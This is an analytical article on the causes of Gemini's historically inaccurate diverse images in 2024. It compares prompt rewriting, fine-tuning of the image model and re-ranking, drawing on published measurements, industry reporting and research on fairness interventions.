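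Still, OpenAI's text was not designed for historical subjects, which it never mentions. It illustrates "grounded in reality" with present-day work, where people in the same occupation should not all be of one gender or race. The same clause also calls for "diverse, inclusive, and exploratory scenes". Another clause, meant to disguise real people, instructs ChatGPT to write "religious figure" instead of "Pope", which would remove the clue that a rewriting model needs. Ars Technica credits OpenAI with "mostly avoiding" Gemini's problem after long refinement of its instructions. In one small example, the Reddit user who complained about the Scandinavian woman gave DALL·E the same prompt and received a white woman.

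### Six ordinary prompts that produced white people

All six prompts tried by a Washington Post reporter, which ranged from a teacher to a gay couple, produced white people. A diversity instruction that covered every picture of a person should have had its clearest effect on ordinary requests like these. They were also the kind of open-ended requests for which Krawczyk had said Google would keep the variety.

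Luck is a poor explanation for six white results in a row. Even if an instruction had made only half of the people in Gemini's images non-white, and each prompt had returned a single picture of one person, this would have happened about once in 64 attempts. More pictures per prompt would make it rarer still.

These ten results would be unlikely if Gemini altered requests at random at a fixed rate, but they don't rule it out. Mitchell had suggested random terms, and a system could just as easily add them at random times. All four requests in the post that began the row had returned women with darker skin. If Gemini altered 40% of requests, the rate that best fits all ten results, and every alteration showed in the picture, the chance that it would alter all four of one person's requests and none of the other's six would be only about one in 800. The person who posted the four results may have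 left out others that didn't fit the pattern, which would make random alteration more plausible than that figure suggests.

Alternatively, Google's rewriting step may have depended on small differences in wording, as OpenAI's did. Baum and Villasenor generated 20 pictures of "a group of rich people", the wording that led OpenAI's system to add "diverse", but slightly fewer than half showed any variety of skin tone. When they requested "a successful person", the rewritten prompts mentioned neither ethnicity nor gender, although OpenAI's instructions, published the previous autumn, had required both for each person in every picture. Either OpenAI had changed those instructions by the spring of 2024 or the language model was not following them.

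DALL·E 2 is a similar case. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) examined 50 of its pictures for the prompt "person" and found that at least 70% showed white people and none showed anyone of East Asian or Southeast Asian descent. Those two regions hold more than a quarter of the world's population, so if OpenAI had added an ethnicity to every such prompt in proportion to world population, the chance of seeing no one from either group would have been less than one in a million. The rewriting step was therefore either switched off when the researchers collected their pictures or active for only some prompts. Likewise, pictures of white people from Gemini do not rule out a rewriting step.

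It is harder to identify wording that would have made a rewriting rule treat The Washington Post's requests differently from the notorious ones. A rule that changed requests for "a pope" but not "a teacher" would do the opposite of what Google said it wanted. Nationality might have triggered the rule in the requests for Australian and German women, but "pope" and "Viking" do not name a modern nationality, and Grogan's text contains no condition based on nationality.

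The timing offers a better explanation. Google was already working on the problem on the Wednesday, and The Washington Post's article does not say how long before the Thursday pause its reporter ran the test. If Google had removed or weakened a diversity instruction in the meantime, Gemini would have gone back to Imagen 2's defaults, and image models of the time tended to draw white people for prompts like these. Robertson's results from the Wednesday look like those of a system in the middle of such a change. The Founding Fathers in her images were almost all white and her set for "an American woman" included two women who looked white, but the senators were not. Gemini also refused to draw German soldiers in her desktop browser but still drew them in a colleague's mobile app.

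Companies often release a change to some users before others, which could explain the differences between the app and the browser. The differences between Robertson's requests are harder to explain this way, unless Google was changing the system while she was using it or had added an exception that covered the Founding Fathers but not the senators. Google would have had good reason to fix the Founding Fathers first, since they were in the most widely shared screenshot. The Washington Post's test would be strong evidence against the prompt-rewriting explanation if the reporter had run it a week earlier, before Google had any reason to intervene.

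## The case for both: a rewriting model that was itself tuned

Google blamed tuning and outsiders blamed prompt rewriting, but both could be involved if Gemini used a fine-tuned language model to rewrite users' requests. In that case, Raghavan was right that the tuning had missed some cases, and the critics were right that Gemini added words to people's requests.

The evidence that Google did this comes from Mike Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, which Pirate Wires published in March 2024. Solana spoke to Google employees but doesn't name any of them.

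### What Solana reported

According to Solana, the chat model recognised a request for a picture and sent it to a smaller language model, used only to rewrite prompts in line with Google's diversity policy. In his example, "show me an auto mechanic" became several descriptions, including an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman with a wrench and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. The system checked these prompts against safety rules on subjects such as self-harm, children and real people. It then generated the pictures and checked those too.

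He also reports that Google used a method called LoRA to train the smaller model on examples written by a third language model. That model worked from a diversity text several pages long, which he calls a "preamble".

The example resembles Gemini's best-known pictures. Its three ethnicities also appear in the picture of four Founding Fathers, and none of its descriptions is of a white person. But Solana's source had probably seen those pictures by then and may have had them in mind. The example also includes a wrench and a hard hat, which have nothing to do with diversity, so the smaller model probably made prompts more detailed in general, even though Solana describes only one purpose for it.

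### From a written policy to a trained model

Engineers first give a large language model the diversity text and an ordinary request, such as the one for a mechanic, and the large model writes the varied descriptions that the text calls for. They repeat this with many requests to build a collection of pairs, each with a short request and the descriptions that should replace it. Engineers call such examples synthetic data because a model wrote them.

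The smaller model then trains on the pairs. Its input is only the short request, and the training adjusts it until it tends to produce descriptions like the large model's. It can then vary the mechanics without the diversity text in its prompt, because the policy is now part of its weights. Solana does not explain why Google would do this, but the usual reason is that a small model that has learned to follow several pages of instructions can answer faster and more cheaply than a large one that has to process them with every request.

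LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes the training itself cheaper. Researchers at Microsoft introduced it in 2021. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in them. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

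Solana gives no sizes, but as an illustration, suppose W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million numbers. B might have 2,048 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 2,048 columns. Their product is the same size as W, but B and A together hold only 32,768 numbers, less than 1% as many. The rank of the correction, 8 here, limits how complex a change training can make. Varying the people in a description is a fairly simple change, so a low rank would probably be enough.

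Engineers can store the correction separately from the original weights and remove it later. Google could therefore have undone this training quickly, but the smaller model would also have lost anything useful it learned from the same examples.

Historical errors could have arisen in two ways. If the diversity text made no exception for historical subjects, the large model would have written examples with diverse Founding Fathers, and the smaller model would have learned to do the same. If the text did make an exception, the sample requests may have included too few historical subjects for the smaller model to learn it. Small models also tend to know less history than large ones, so the smaller model would have had more trouble working out the exception on its own.

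### How far to trust the report

Solana's article is openly hostile. It refers to "woke lunacy" at Google, and it defines "overdiversification", supposedly the technical term for Gemini's problem, as erasing white people from human history. Solana wanted to show how much diversity policy had distorted the company's work, and a complicated system helps that argument. When he suggested to one source that Google had "three entire models all kind of designed for adding diversity", the source agreed and added that "we spend probably half of our engineering hours on this".

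By Solana's own description, that is an exaggeration. Only the smaller model added diversity to a user's request. The chat model just passed the request on, and the large model had only written the training examples beforehand. The source worked close to what Solana calls the safety architecture, so "this" may also have included ordinary safety work.

The technical details are more believable than the framing. A writer who only wanted to embarrass Google had no need to mention LoRA or synthetic data, and the parts he describes make engineering sense together. Some signs suggest a non-specialist summarising what he had heard. For example, he says the diffusion model itself checks prompts against safety policy, which developers normally leave to separate classifiers. He introduces the description with the word "Roughly" and does not say how many people confirmed it.

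Solana did have contacts inside Google. He writes that Pirate Wires had published Pichai's memo to staff in full, and Fortune (2024) reported that Google had confirmed the authenticity of a letter that appears to be the same memo. But Albergotti published the memo too, and almost anyone at a company with more than 150,000 employees could have passed it on, so it is not evidence that Solana's contacts worked on Gemini. Later in March, *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) quoted former employees who also blamed the company's culture. Their accounts support Solana's picture of Google as a workplace but have little bearing on whether its engineers trained a rewriting model.

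He reports that, according to people close to the project, the Gemini team had received a warning about overdiversification before the launch. If that is right, Google knew about the problem when it launched the feature. This is consistent with Brin's complaint that the testing had not been thorough.

Google published its main explanation before Solana's article appeared. In his remarks that May, as Bloomberg and Business Insider reported them, Pichai neither confirmed nor denied Solana's description. The US House Judiciary Committee may have been able to check it. In a press release of 2 March, distributed by Public (2024), the committee demanded all documents on the "inputs and content moderation" for Gemini's image generation. That demand would clearly have covered a diversity text of several pages.

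Solana's account seems to conflict with some of the earlier evidence for prompt rewriting. If Google had trained the policy into a separate model, the chat model would not have needed a diversity instruction, yet Grogan apparently got the chat model to repeat one. Gemini's reply about the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor also suggests that the chat model had received a request for variety. Google may have used both, with a short instruction for the chat model and a trained rewriting model after it. The two accounts do agree about children. Grogan's text included a rule against mentioning them, and Solana lists them among the subjects that the safety checks blocked, so a rewritten prompt that mentioned a child would have produced no picture.

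### Google's own research on rewriting prompts

Google had already built something similar by the end of 2023. *Prompt Expansion for Adaptive Text-to-Image Generation* (Datta, Ku and colleagues, 2023) described a small language model that turned one request into a set of longer prompts for the first version of Imagen, Google's image model. The set was meant to produce variety. A year earlier, *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Hao, Chi and colleagues, 2022) had described a language model fine-tuned at Microsoft to rewrite requests for another image model, Stable Diffusion, but that system looked for the single best prompt.

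Datta and colleagues had noticed that image models tend to produce similar images for the same prompt. When they asked a model similar to Imagen for jack-o'-lantern designs, it produced four that looked much the same. They wanted variety in everything the user hadn't specified, from the lighting to the sex of a doctor, partly because a varied set is more likely to include a picture the user likes.

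They built their training examples backwards, starting from about 120,000 attractive images, two thirds of them natural and the rest generated. Software described each image and added terms for its style. A large language model then shortened the descriptions in stages until they resembled requests a user might type. This produced 600,000 pairs, each with a short request and a long prompt.

The team used the pairs to train a one-billion-weight version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. They chose a small model because it would have to run before a slow image model without adding much delay. The trained model then expanded new requests, and Imagen generated pictures from the expanded prompts. The team kept only the prompts whose pictures matched both the expanded prompt and the original request well enough, and used them for a second round of training.

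This is close to Solana's description of a small language model that rewrites prompts for an image model and was trained on examples that a larger language model helped to write. But here the larger model wrote the short requests rather than the long descriptions, and it did not work from a diversity text. The first round of training also used a different technique, prompt tuning, which adjusts a string of numbers placed before every request and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

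To measure variety, the researchers converted each picture into a list of numbers summarising its content and calculated how much the lists differed. The score was 0.00582 when Imagen received the plain request and 0.00746 when it received prompts from the fully trained model, an increase of 28%. The increase was small compared with the spread of the scores, but it appeared across different types of request. Prompts from a much larger language model, which was given only a few examples of rewriting in its instructions, scored 0.00726. Fine-tuning was therefore not essential for variety, and its main benefit may have been to let a small model do the rewriting.

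The trained model sometimes varied people too, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. It expanded "angular eyebrows" into descriptions of a man, a young woman and a young boy. For a woman in a long orange and white dress, it wrote one prompt that described her in a traditional Indian wedding dress. So Google could have got some variety of age, sex and culture without any diversity policy, but it would hardly have got four non-white Founding Fathers out of four that way.

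The team's tests probably would not have exposed Gemini's problem. Human raters judged whether a picture contained the details specified in the request. A request for a Founding Father does not specify a race, so a picture of an Asian man in a colonial coat might have passed.

The paper thanks product teams at Google for guidance on "deployment", so someone was evidently considering using the method in a product. The paper does not name Gemini. The prompt rewriter that Google Cloud later offered to developers works in a similar way. In an example from its documentation, it turns a request for a raccoon in formal clothes into two different descriptions, one for each picture.

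### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3, published four months before Gemini's troubles, compared better instructions with an extra rewriting model. GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, already wrote the prompts for DALL·E 3, and OpenAI tuned the system prompt that guided it. Separately, OpenAI tried having a second model rewrite those prompts, either GPT-4 or a fine-tuned version of the older GPT-3.5. It then scored each combination on how well it achieved what OpenAI called its "idealized behavior".

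| System prompt | No second rewriter | GPT-4 as second rewriter | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as second rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

Tuning the system prompt added 3.2 points on its own, and the fine-tuned rewriter added 10.3. Together they added 16.3, which is 2.8 more than the 13.5 expected if the two had worked independently. With GPT-4 as the second rewriter, the difference is only 0.5.

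The second round of rewriting had about three times the effect of better instructions. Fine-tuning does not seem to be the reason, because GPT-4 did roughly as well in the same role. Fine-tuning may have let an older model match a newer one, and Google would have wanted much the same benefit from the arrangement Solana describes. OpenAI gives no margin of error or number of test prompts, so the gain of 2.8 points could be partly due to chance.

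These scores measure compliance with OpenAI's aims rather than historical accuracy. Its tests for demographic bias checked whether the system added race and gender to the prompts that should have them, and how evenly it distributed them. OpenAI warns that the scores are only meaningful in relation to each other, so 77.1 does not mean that 77% of prompts were right. The card does not specify whether the test prompts included historical subjects. If they did not, a system that varied the race and gender of the Founding Fathers would have lost no points for it. A higher score could even accompany more historical errors, because a rewriter that applies a policy more consistently will also do so on prompts where the policy does not belong.

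OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, which had a tuned system prompt and no second rewriter, citing speed as one reason. If Google added a trained rewriting model, that model may have enforced variety more strongly than OpenAI's version did, which could help explain why Gemini's historical errors were so much more noticeable. The comparison is loose because the two companies may have had different goals.

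OpenAI also warned in the system card about a fault very like Gemini's. It uses "grounding" to mean adding specific details to a vague prompt, and it found that early versions were prone to "over-grounding", which changed details the user had given or added ones that did not belong. In one example, the system added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene of tiny potato kings in a palace made of golden potatoes. Gemini's treatment of the Founding Fathers looks like the same mistake on a more sensitive subject.

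When "Japanese" was the only word added to a description of an elderly man reading in a park, DALL·E 3 changed the background as well as the man. Similarly, adding only "Native American" to a prompt might have been enough for Imagen 2 to give one of Gemini's Founding Fathers a headdress.

Prompt rewriting can also preserve a person's race. In one prompt, OpenAI's system replaced Nelson Mandela's name with "a well-respected elderly black politician". The part of the original prompt quoted in the card did not mention his race, so the language model apparently supplied it from information it had about him. A rewriting model with information about the Founding Fathers could have specified their race too, if its instructions or training had called for it.

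### What each account predicts

The table below takes Google's "tuning" to mean fine-tuning of Imagen 2, which is the reading furthest from prompt rewriting.

A written instruction and a fine-tuned rewriting model would produce similar pictures, but they differ most in how Google could fix them. Ars Technica, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, suggested that Google could change its system instructions to stop adding diversity to historical subjects. A fine-tuned rewriting model would have no such instructions to edit, but Google could bypass it while retraining it.

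None of the accounts fully explains the refusals. But in the chain Solana describes, the safety check comes after the rewriting, so the words it adds could trigger a filter that the user's original request would have passed.

| Question | Google fine-tuned Imagen 2 | A language model followed a written diversity instruction | Google fine-tuned a rewriting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Imagen 2 draw when used alone? | Varied people, even in historical scenes | Its usual defaults, so mostly white Founding Fathers | Its usual defaults, so mostly white Founding Fathers |
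| What text reaches Imagen 2? | No race or sex beyond what the user's request states | Added races and sexes | Added races and sexes, even with no diversity instruction in any system prompt |
| What happens to a request for white people? | Imagen 2 draws them, unless fine-tuning weakened its response to the word "white" | The request passes unchanged if the instruction covers only missing details | The request usually passes unchanged, with occasional changes if the training examples included few like it |
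| Why are there refusals? | A separate cause | A separate cause, or a filter that reacts to added words | A separate cause, or a filter that reacts to added words |
| How fast is a repair? | Weeks to retrain, less to restore an earlier version | Minutes to edit, longer to test | Days or weeks to retrain, minutes to bypass |

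## Whether the image model itself caused the errors

The images Imagen 2 generated outside Gemini help to show whether the variety came from the model's own weights. Google published some of the relevant figures in August 2024, when it described Imagen 2's successor.

### What Google measured

Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) compares the two models in two tests. One used generic requests for people, and in the other, a separate team generated 100 images for each of 140 professions. Classifiers then sorted the people in the images by apparent age, gender and skin tone.

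For skin tone, Google used the Monk scale, which has ten shades from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). The sociologist Ellis Monk designed it to cover darker skin better than older scales. Google grouped the shades into four bands.

| Share of images | Imagen 2, generic requests | Imagen 3, generic requests | Imagen 2, professions | Imagen 3, professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk 1–3 (lightest) | 69.2% | 63.6% | 71% | 59% |
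| Monk 4–6 | 21.9% | 18.1% | 24% | 27% |
| Monk 7–8 | 8.1% | 16.7% | 5% | 13% |
| Monk 9–10 (darkest) | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Perceived as male | 67.3% | 62.5% | 70% | 64% |

Imagen 2 seems typical of image models in this respect. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* found that at least 70% of the people generated by both DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion were white, which is close to Imagen 2's 69.2%, although that study recorded race rather than skin tone.

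Google also counted prompts with "homogeneous outputs", meaning every image for the prompt fell into the same category. With Imagen 2, half of the generic prompts produced only one gender and about 26% produced only one band of skin tone. With Imagen 3, these shares fell to about 15% for gender and 20% for skin tone. If either model was trained for variety, it was more likely Imagen 3.

### From percentages to four Founding Fathers

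If Gemini had passed a generic request to Imagen 2 unchanged and displayed four independently drawn pictures, the chance of each falling outside the lightest band would have been 1 − 0.692, or 0.308. The chance that all four did would have been 0.308⁴, or about 0.9%.

That is only a rough guide to the Founding Fathers, partly because skin tone is not race. The chance that at least three of the four pictures fall outside the lightest band is about 9%, but an Asian man can easily fall into that band, and white people often fall outside it. Balestrio (2026) tested a later Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*. Software classified 95.9% of the people as white, but their average Monk scores still ranged from about 4.2 to 5.1, depending on the prompt. Balestrio attributes some of this to blush and warm makeup on the women's faces. So the share of Imagen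 2's people who looked non-white was probably well below 30.8%.

The pictures were not really independent either. The 69.2% is an average over many prompts, and an image model can produce mostly light-skinned people for one prompt and mostly dark-skinned people for another. The Washington Post found that Stable Diffusion XL drew only non-white people when asked for a person receiving social services, although 63% of food stamp recipients in the US were white. In the extreme case, if each prompt always produced the same skin-tone band, the chance of four darker-skinned people would be 30.8% instead of 0.9%.

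In Google's test of Imagen 2, 50% of prompts produced images showing only one gender, and 26% produced images showing only one band of skin tone. With four independent images per prompt, chance alone would give about 22% and 23%. Google doesn't state how many images it generated per prompt. If it generated more than four, chance would explain even less of the sameness.

Pictures with "Founding Father" in their captions mostly show the same few white men, so an unaltered Imagen 2 should have drawn white men more often for this request than for a generic one. The chance that it would produce the viral result was therefore probably far below 0.9%.

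Viral examples are also a selected sample, because people post surprising pictures and ignore the rest. Even at 0.9%, 10,000 requests would produce about 90 sets with nobody in the lightest band, and one is enough to start an argument. But the post with the Founding Fathers also contained two Vikings and two popes, none of them white. If the person who posted them received only those eight pictures, the chance of all eight falling outside the lightest band was about 1 in 12,000, assuming independent draws. Robertson and a colleague at The Verge then got similar errors from only a few prompts, which selection can't explain.

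### How far the figures can be trusted

Google was measuring its own model, and it had a mild interest in making Imagen 2 look limited beside the model it was introducing. It also doesn't say whether a rewriting step was on during the tests. If one was on and added ethnicities, Imagen 2 alone must have been even less varied than measured, which would strengthen the case that its weights didn't cause the errors.

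A more serious problem is that the Imagen 2 in the Gemini app may not have been the version Google tested. Google warns that products using Imagen 3 may perform differently from the configuration it evaluated, and the same could easily be true of Imagen 2. Raghavan's account is also compatible with the app having used an altered copy. Google Cloud lists three numbered releases of Imagen 1 and 2, so at least one of those models existed in more than one version. The published figures are also consistent with Google having trained Imagen 2 for variety before February 2024, undone that training after the row, and then measured the result.

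### Imagen 2 without the Gemini chat model

A more direct check was to compare Gemini with other products that used the same image model. Google had announced at the launch that Imagen 2 also powered an experimental version of Search, a standalone image tool called ImageFX, and Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers. If ImageFX drew medieval kings correctly while Gemini did not, the shared image model was probably not at fault.

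A journalist at Tom's Guide tried this during the week of the pause. He gave ImageFX prompts about people in medieval England and wrote that the results "correctly reflected the historical reality". This is the best direct evidence that the fault lay outside the shared model, but it is limited. He does not give the exact prompts or the number of pictures, and he had to compare his results with other users' screenshots because Google had already stopped Gemini from drawing people.

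He also assumed that ImageFX sent prompts straight to Imagen 2. Google's *Try ImageFX and MusicFX, our newest generative AI tools in Labs* describes a tool for "simple text prompts" and doesn't mention a chat model or a diversity step. But ImageFX was more than an image model. It had "expressive chips", which let users swap parts of a prompt for related ideas. It also had filters, and CNET's *Google ImageFX Review* found that it rejected some harmless prompts.

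The cloud service would have allowed a cleaner test. Google Cloud turns on prompt rewriting by default only for later models, so developers' prompts probably reached Imagen 2 as written. Sending it the prompt "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" a hundred times would have given strong evidence of whether the image model itself caused the errors. Outsiders can no longer run that test, because Google scheduled Imagen 2's removal from the service for September 2025.

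Google DeepMind's *Imagen 2* attributes the model's lifelike pictures to "the natural distribution of its training data" and contrasts this with "a pre-programmed style". That sentence is about realism, so it doesn't rule out training for variety. The same page describes one way Google steered the model. A separate program scored the training images for qualities such as lighting and sharpness, and Imagen 2 learned to give more weight to those with high scores. Google DeepMind mentions nothing similar for race or sex.

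Meta's image generator, Imagine, made the same kind of mistake with a different image model. Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) reports that Imagine drew Black popes and diverse Founding Fathers, and returned a group of Asian women for "a group of people in American colonial times". So the errors did not depend on something unique to Imagen 2. But Meta could have trained its own model for variety, so the similarity does not show that either company used prompt rewriting.

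Later Google models also seem to have been less varied outside the Gemini app. For *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, Gisselbaek, Berger-Estilita and colleagues (2025) generated 400 pictures of hospital executives with Imagen 3 in Gemini in October 2024. Reviewers judged 51.5% of the executives to be white and 50.3% to be men. Only 42% of the chief financial officers were men, compared with 65% in real US hospitals and all 100 that DALL·E 3 drew. In Google's own test of Imagen 3 on professions, by contrast, 64% of the people looked male. The jobs and methods differ, so this only hints that the app added variety the model lacked.

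Researchers who used Google's models without the app have found very little racial variety. Balestrio generated images of 1,600 people with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image through Google's cloud service, and none was classified as Black or Asian. Mucher, Pham and colleagues generated 15,000 images with Imagen 4 Fast for *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), and a classifier identified only 172 of the people as Black. The model overrepresented white people by 20% compared with US census data when given prompts about occupations.

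Prompt rewriting is on by default for Imagen 4 Fast, and Mucher and colleagues don't mention turning it off. If it was on, the model overrepresented white people despite it. The researchers could not have read the rewritten prompts, because Google's service returns a rewritten prompt only when the original has fewer than 30 words, and all of their prompts were longer.

### An image model trained for variety

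Google could have trained an image model to vary race and sex, as researchers had already published a method for doing so. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023), Shen, Du and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw the faces of people in 1,000 occupations. Classifiers estimated the gender and race of each face. The training program then calculated the smallest set of changes that would give each batch of faces an equal mix, and adjusted the model to make those changes more likely. It also penalized unrealistic faces and unnecessary changes to the rest of the picture.

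In their main experiment, the team applied LoRA to the text encoder, the part of an image model that converts the prompt into numbers. Changing the part that draws the picture tended to spoil the texture of the skin. Solana says Google used LoRA on its rewriting model.

They measured bias by taking every pair of groups, finding the difference between their shares of the images, and averaging the differences:

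bias = average of |share of group i − share of group j|

An even mix scores 0. The maximum is 1 for two genders and 0.5 for the four racial groups in the study, one of which combined white, Middle Eastern and Latino people. On 50 occupations that were not in the training set, gender bias fell from 0.67 to 0.16, equivalent to a split of 58 to 42, and racial bias fell from 0.42 to 0.09.

A model like this could easily have produced the viral picture if its training had carried over fully to images of Founding Fathers. If the four groups were equally common, each person would have a 75% chance of coming from outside the group that includes white people, and all four people in a picture would come from outside it about 32% of the time.

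But the training carried over only partly. Shen and colleagues also tried 40 prompts with styles and settings not seen in training, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." Racial bias on these fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. If one group dominated and the other three were equally rare, a score of 0.30 would mean that the dominant group still made up 70% of the people. The chance that four out of four people came from the other groups would then be 0.8%, about as low as in the calculation for the untouched Imagen 2.

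Racial bias on prompts with more varied styles and settings fell from 0.37 to 0.19 when the team added such prompts, along with sports and personal descriptions, to the training set. Google could have trained on a much wider range. For this explanation to work, it would have had to train Imagen 2 so broadly that the model diversified even eighteenth-century politicians, without including examples that taught it when not to.

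Google's figures for Imagen 2 are evidence against such training in the shared model, but they don't rule it out in a version made only for Gemini. Shen and colleagues released their corrections as small add-ons for Stable Diffusion, and Google could have attached something similar to Imagen 2 in the app while leaving ImageFX alone. That would fit Raghavan's phrase "built on top of", the accurate medieval pictures from ImageFX and the later measurements. It would not explain why Gemini described the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor as a diverse group in a text-only reply. It would also have been the more expensive choice, since The Washington Post notes that applying rules around a model costs less than fine-tuning it.

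Researchers have continued to work on both kinds of fix. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) tested SDXL-Inc, a more inclusive version of Stable Diffusion XL, and, separately, a method with a GPT language model "in the loop". More recent methods, such as the one in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (2026), are meant to control the mix of people or other attributes during generation, without retraining. That method is for models that take no text prompt, so it would not transfer directly to a system like Gemini.

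### Choosing the darker pictures

Mitchell's second hypothesis is that Gemini re-ranked images by skin tone, which would require no change to Imagen 2 or to the prompt. Google's figures can be used to estimate the effect if Gemini had shown the four pictures with the darkest skin tones out of ten.

Re-ranking would have been very effective for a generic request. If 30.8% of Imagen 2's people fell outside the lightest skin-tone band, a batch of ten independent pictures would include at least four of them about 37% of the time, enough to fill a set of four. Without any selection, all four pictures shown would fall outside that band only 0.9% of the time. Re-ranking could therefore account for the early complaints about pictures of Australian and German women, in which all the women were darker-skinned.

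Filling the display with non-white Founding Fathers would have been much harder, as the earlier estimate of one success in a thousand requests suggested. For Google to do this half the time with batches of ten, more than a third of the Founding Fathers that Imagen 2 generated would have had to be non-white. If only one in twenty were, Google would have needed batches of more than 70 pictures for the same success rate, about 18 times as many as it displayed, and few companies would pay for that in a free product.

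A preference for darker skin does not easily explain the female pope either, because it would not favor women. Imagen 2 would already have had to draw female popes fairly often for one to appear beside a Black man in a set of two. Google could also have ranked pictures by sex, but that would not explain why there were no women among the Founding Fathers.

Re-ranking also conflicts with the Washington Post reporter's six ordinary prompts, all of which produced white people. At Imagen 2's measured rates, about 97% of batches of ten would include at least one person outside the lightest skin-tone band, and re-ranking would have put that person first. The conflict is weaker because the reporter judged race rather than skin tone, and Google may already have switched re-ranking off by then. Even a working re-ranking step could have produced the historical errors only in combination with a prompt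 that encouraged them or a specially trained Imagen 2.

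## Whether a diversity instruction alone can produce historical errors

If Imagen 2 seldom drew non-white Founding Fathers without a diversity instruction, prompt rewriting can explain Gemini's images only if a short instruction can make an ordinary image model draw them. Researchers can test this without access to Gemini by adding such an instruction to prompts for other image models and checking the images for historical errors.

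*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of adding diversity instructions to requests given to DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. In one example, DALL·E 3 drew the Founding Fathers as a racially mixed group when the request included such an instruction.

### The Factuality Tax experiment

The team, at the University of California, Los Angeles, needed many historical subjects whose racial or gender makeup was known. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o list famous events since 1700 from around the world, with the roles people played in each. A program searched Wikipedia for passages about the race or sex of the people in each role, and GPT-4o used these passages to record which groups were present and which was the largest. The finished set paired 756 roles with their events, 600 for testing race and 156 for testing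 gender. Two volunteers checked 130 of them and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

The team asked each image model to show the faces of representative people in each role, then repeated the request with one of two instructions taken from earlier research. The first was to show people "from diverse racial groups". The second was to show the scene as it would look if anyone could hold the role "irrespective of their skin color or races". Each instruction also had a version for gender.

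FairFace, a program that classifies faces, sorted the people in the pictures into seven racial groups and two genders. The most useful score is the share of the seven groups for which a picture was accurate, meaning that it included a group that had been present or left out one that had not.

DALL·E 3 scored 64.90% with the plain request, or about four and a half groups out of seven. The two instructions lowered this to 56.63% and 56.39%, or just under four groups. DALL·E 3 also drew too many groups, about 3.6 without an instruction and about 4.3 with one, while the real roles had involved 2.3 on average.

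The drop is more informative than the scores. Most groups were absent from most roles, so marking all seven as absent every time would score about 68%, better than DALL·E 3 did even with the plain request. FairFace may also have misclassified some faces, and one misclassified face in a crowd is enough to record a group that isn't in the image. But it would have made such mistakes with and without the instructions.

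Stable Diffusion's score fell less than DALL·E 3's, from 63.70% to 60.79% with one instruction and 58.56% with the other. Stable Diffusion is the cleaner test because no language model rewrote its prompts. OpenAI's system rewrites prompts for DALL·E 3 by default, so it may have added some variety even to the plain request. It may also have expanded and strengthened the team's instructions, which would help explain the larger drop. Or DALL·E 3 may follow prompts more closely, as Google said of Imagen 2.

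The instructions increased the number of racial groups in 54.7% of cases, and about two thirds of those pictures, or roughly 35% of all cases, also became less accurate. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since an image model can draw different people each time it receives the same prompt.

The gender results are less reliable. The published scores for Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 3 under the "diverse" instruction are identical to two decimal places on all four of the study's measures, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. It also affects the paper's main figure, a 181.66% increase in how far the pictures departed from real levels of diversity, because that figure is the average of four DALL·E 3 results, including the doubtful one. For race alone, the increases were 50% and 63%.

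Wan and colleagues could not include Gemini in their experiment because Google had stopped it from generating images of people. The experiment shows that a diversity instruction alone can cause errors like Gemini's, but it cannot show that Gemini had such an instruction.

### Reading the rewritten text

Wan and colleagues knew the instruction because they had added it themselves. Baum and Villasenor tested a finished product, but they could read OpenAI's rewritten prompts and so separate the effect of the rewriting from that of the image model. A person's race came from the rewriting step if the rewritten prompt specified it and the picture matched, and from the image model if the prompt left it open.

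OpenAI's system added the word "diverse" to "a group of rich people" but not to "rich people", and the addition made a difference. The ten pictures for "rich people" showed little variety, while nearly half of those for "a group of rich people" showed some. Even the more varied pictures included notably few people of Asian ancestry. "Diverse" does not name an ethnicity, so which people are added still depends on the image model.

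The image model supplied the young white men in the pictures of "a successful person". The pictures all looked corporate because a typical rewritten prompt specified a tailored suit and an office with a view of the city skyline.

The same check would have worked on Gemini, but Google did not show users the text that reached Imagen 2, so outsiders had to rely on what Gemini wrote about itself.

### Why Gemini's pictures were so extreme

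The Guardian objected that an instruction to diversify should not, by itself, produce results as extreme as Gemini's. The evidence partly supports this. The diversity instructions in the Factuality Tax experiment lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy by about eight percentage points, and many pictures showed no additional racial groups. Those averages give no reason to expect that all four Founding Fathers would appear as people of colour.

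In some systems, a general instruction does even less. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, studied newer image generators in which a language model interprets the request under a system prompt. They scored how skewed the people in the pictures were, from 0 for an even mix to 1 for the greatest skew. A fixed fairness instruction made the pictures slightly less varied in two systems, raising the score from 0.859 to 0.880 in one and from 0.857 to 0.872 in the other.

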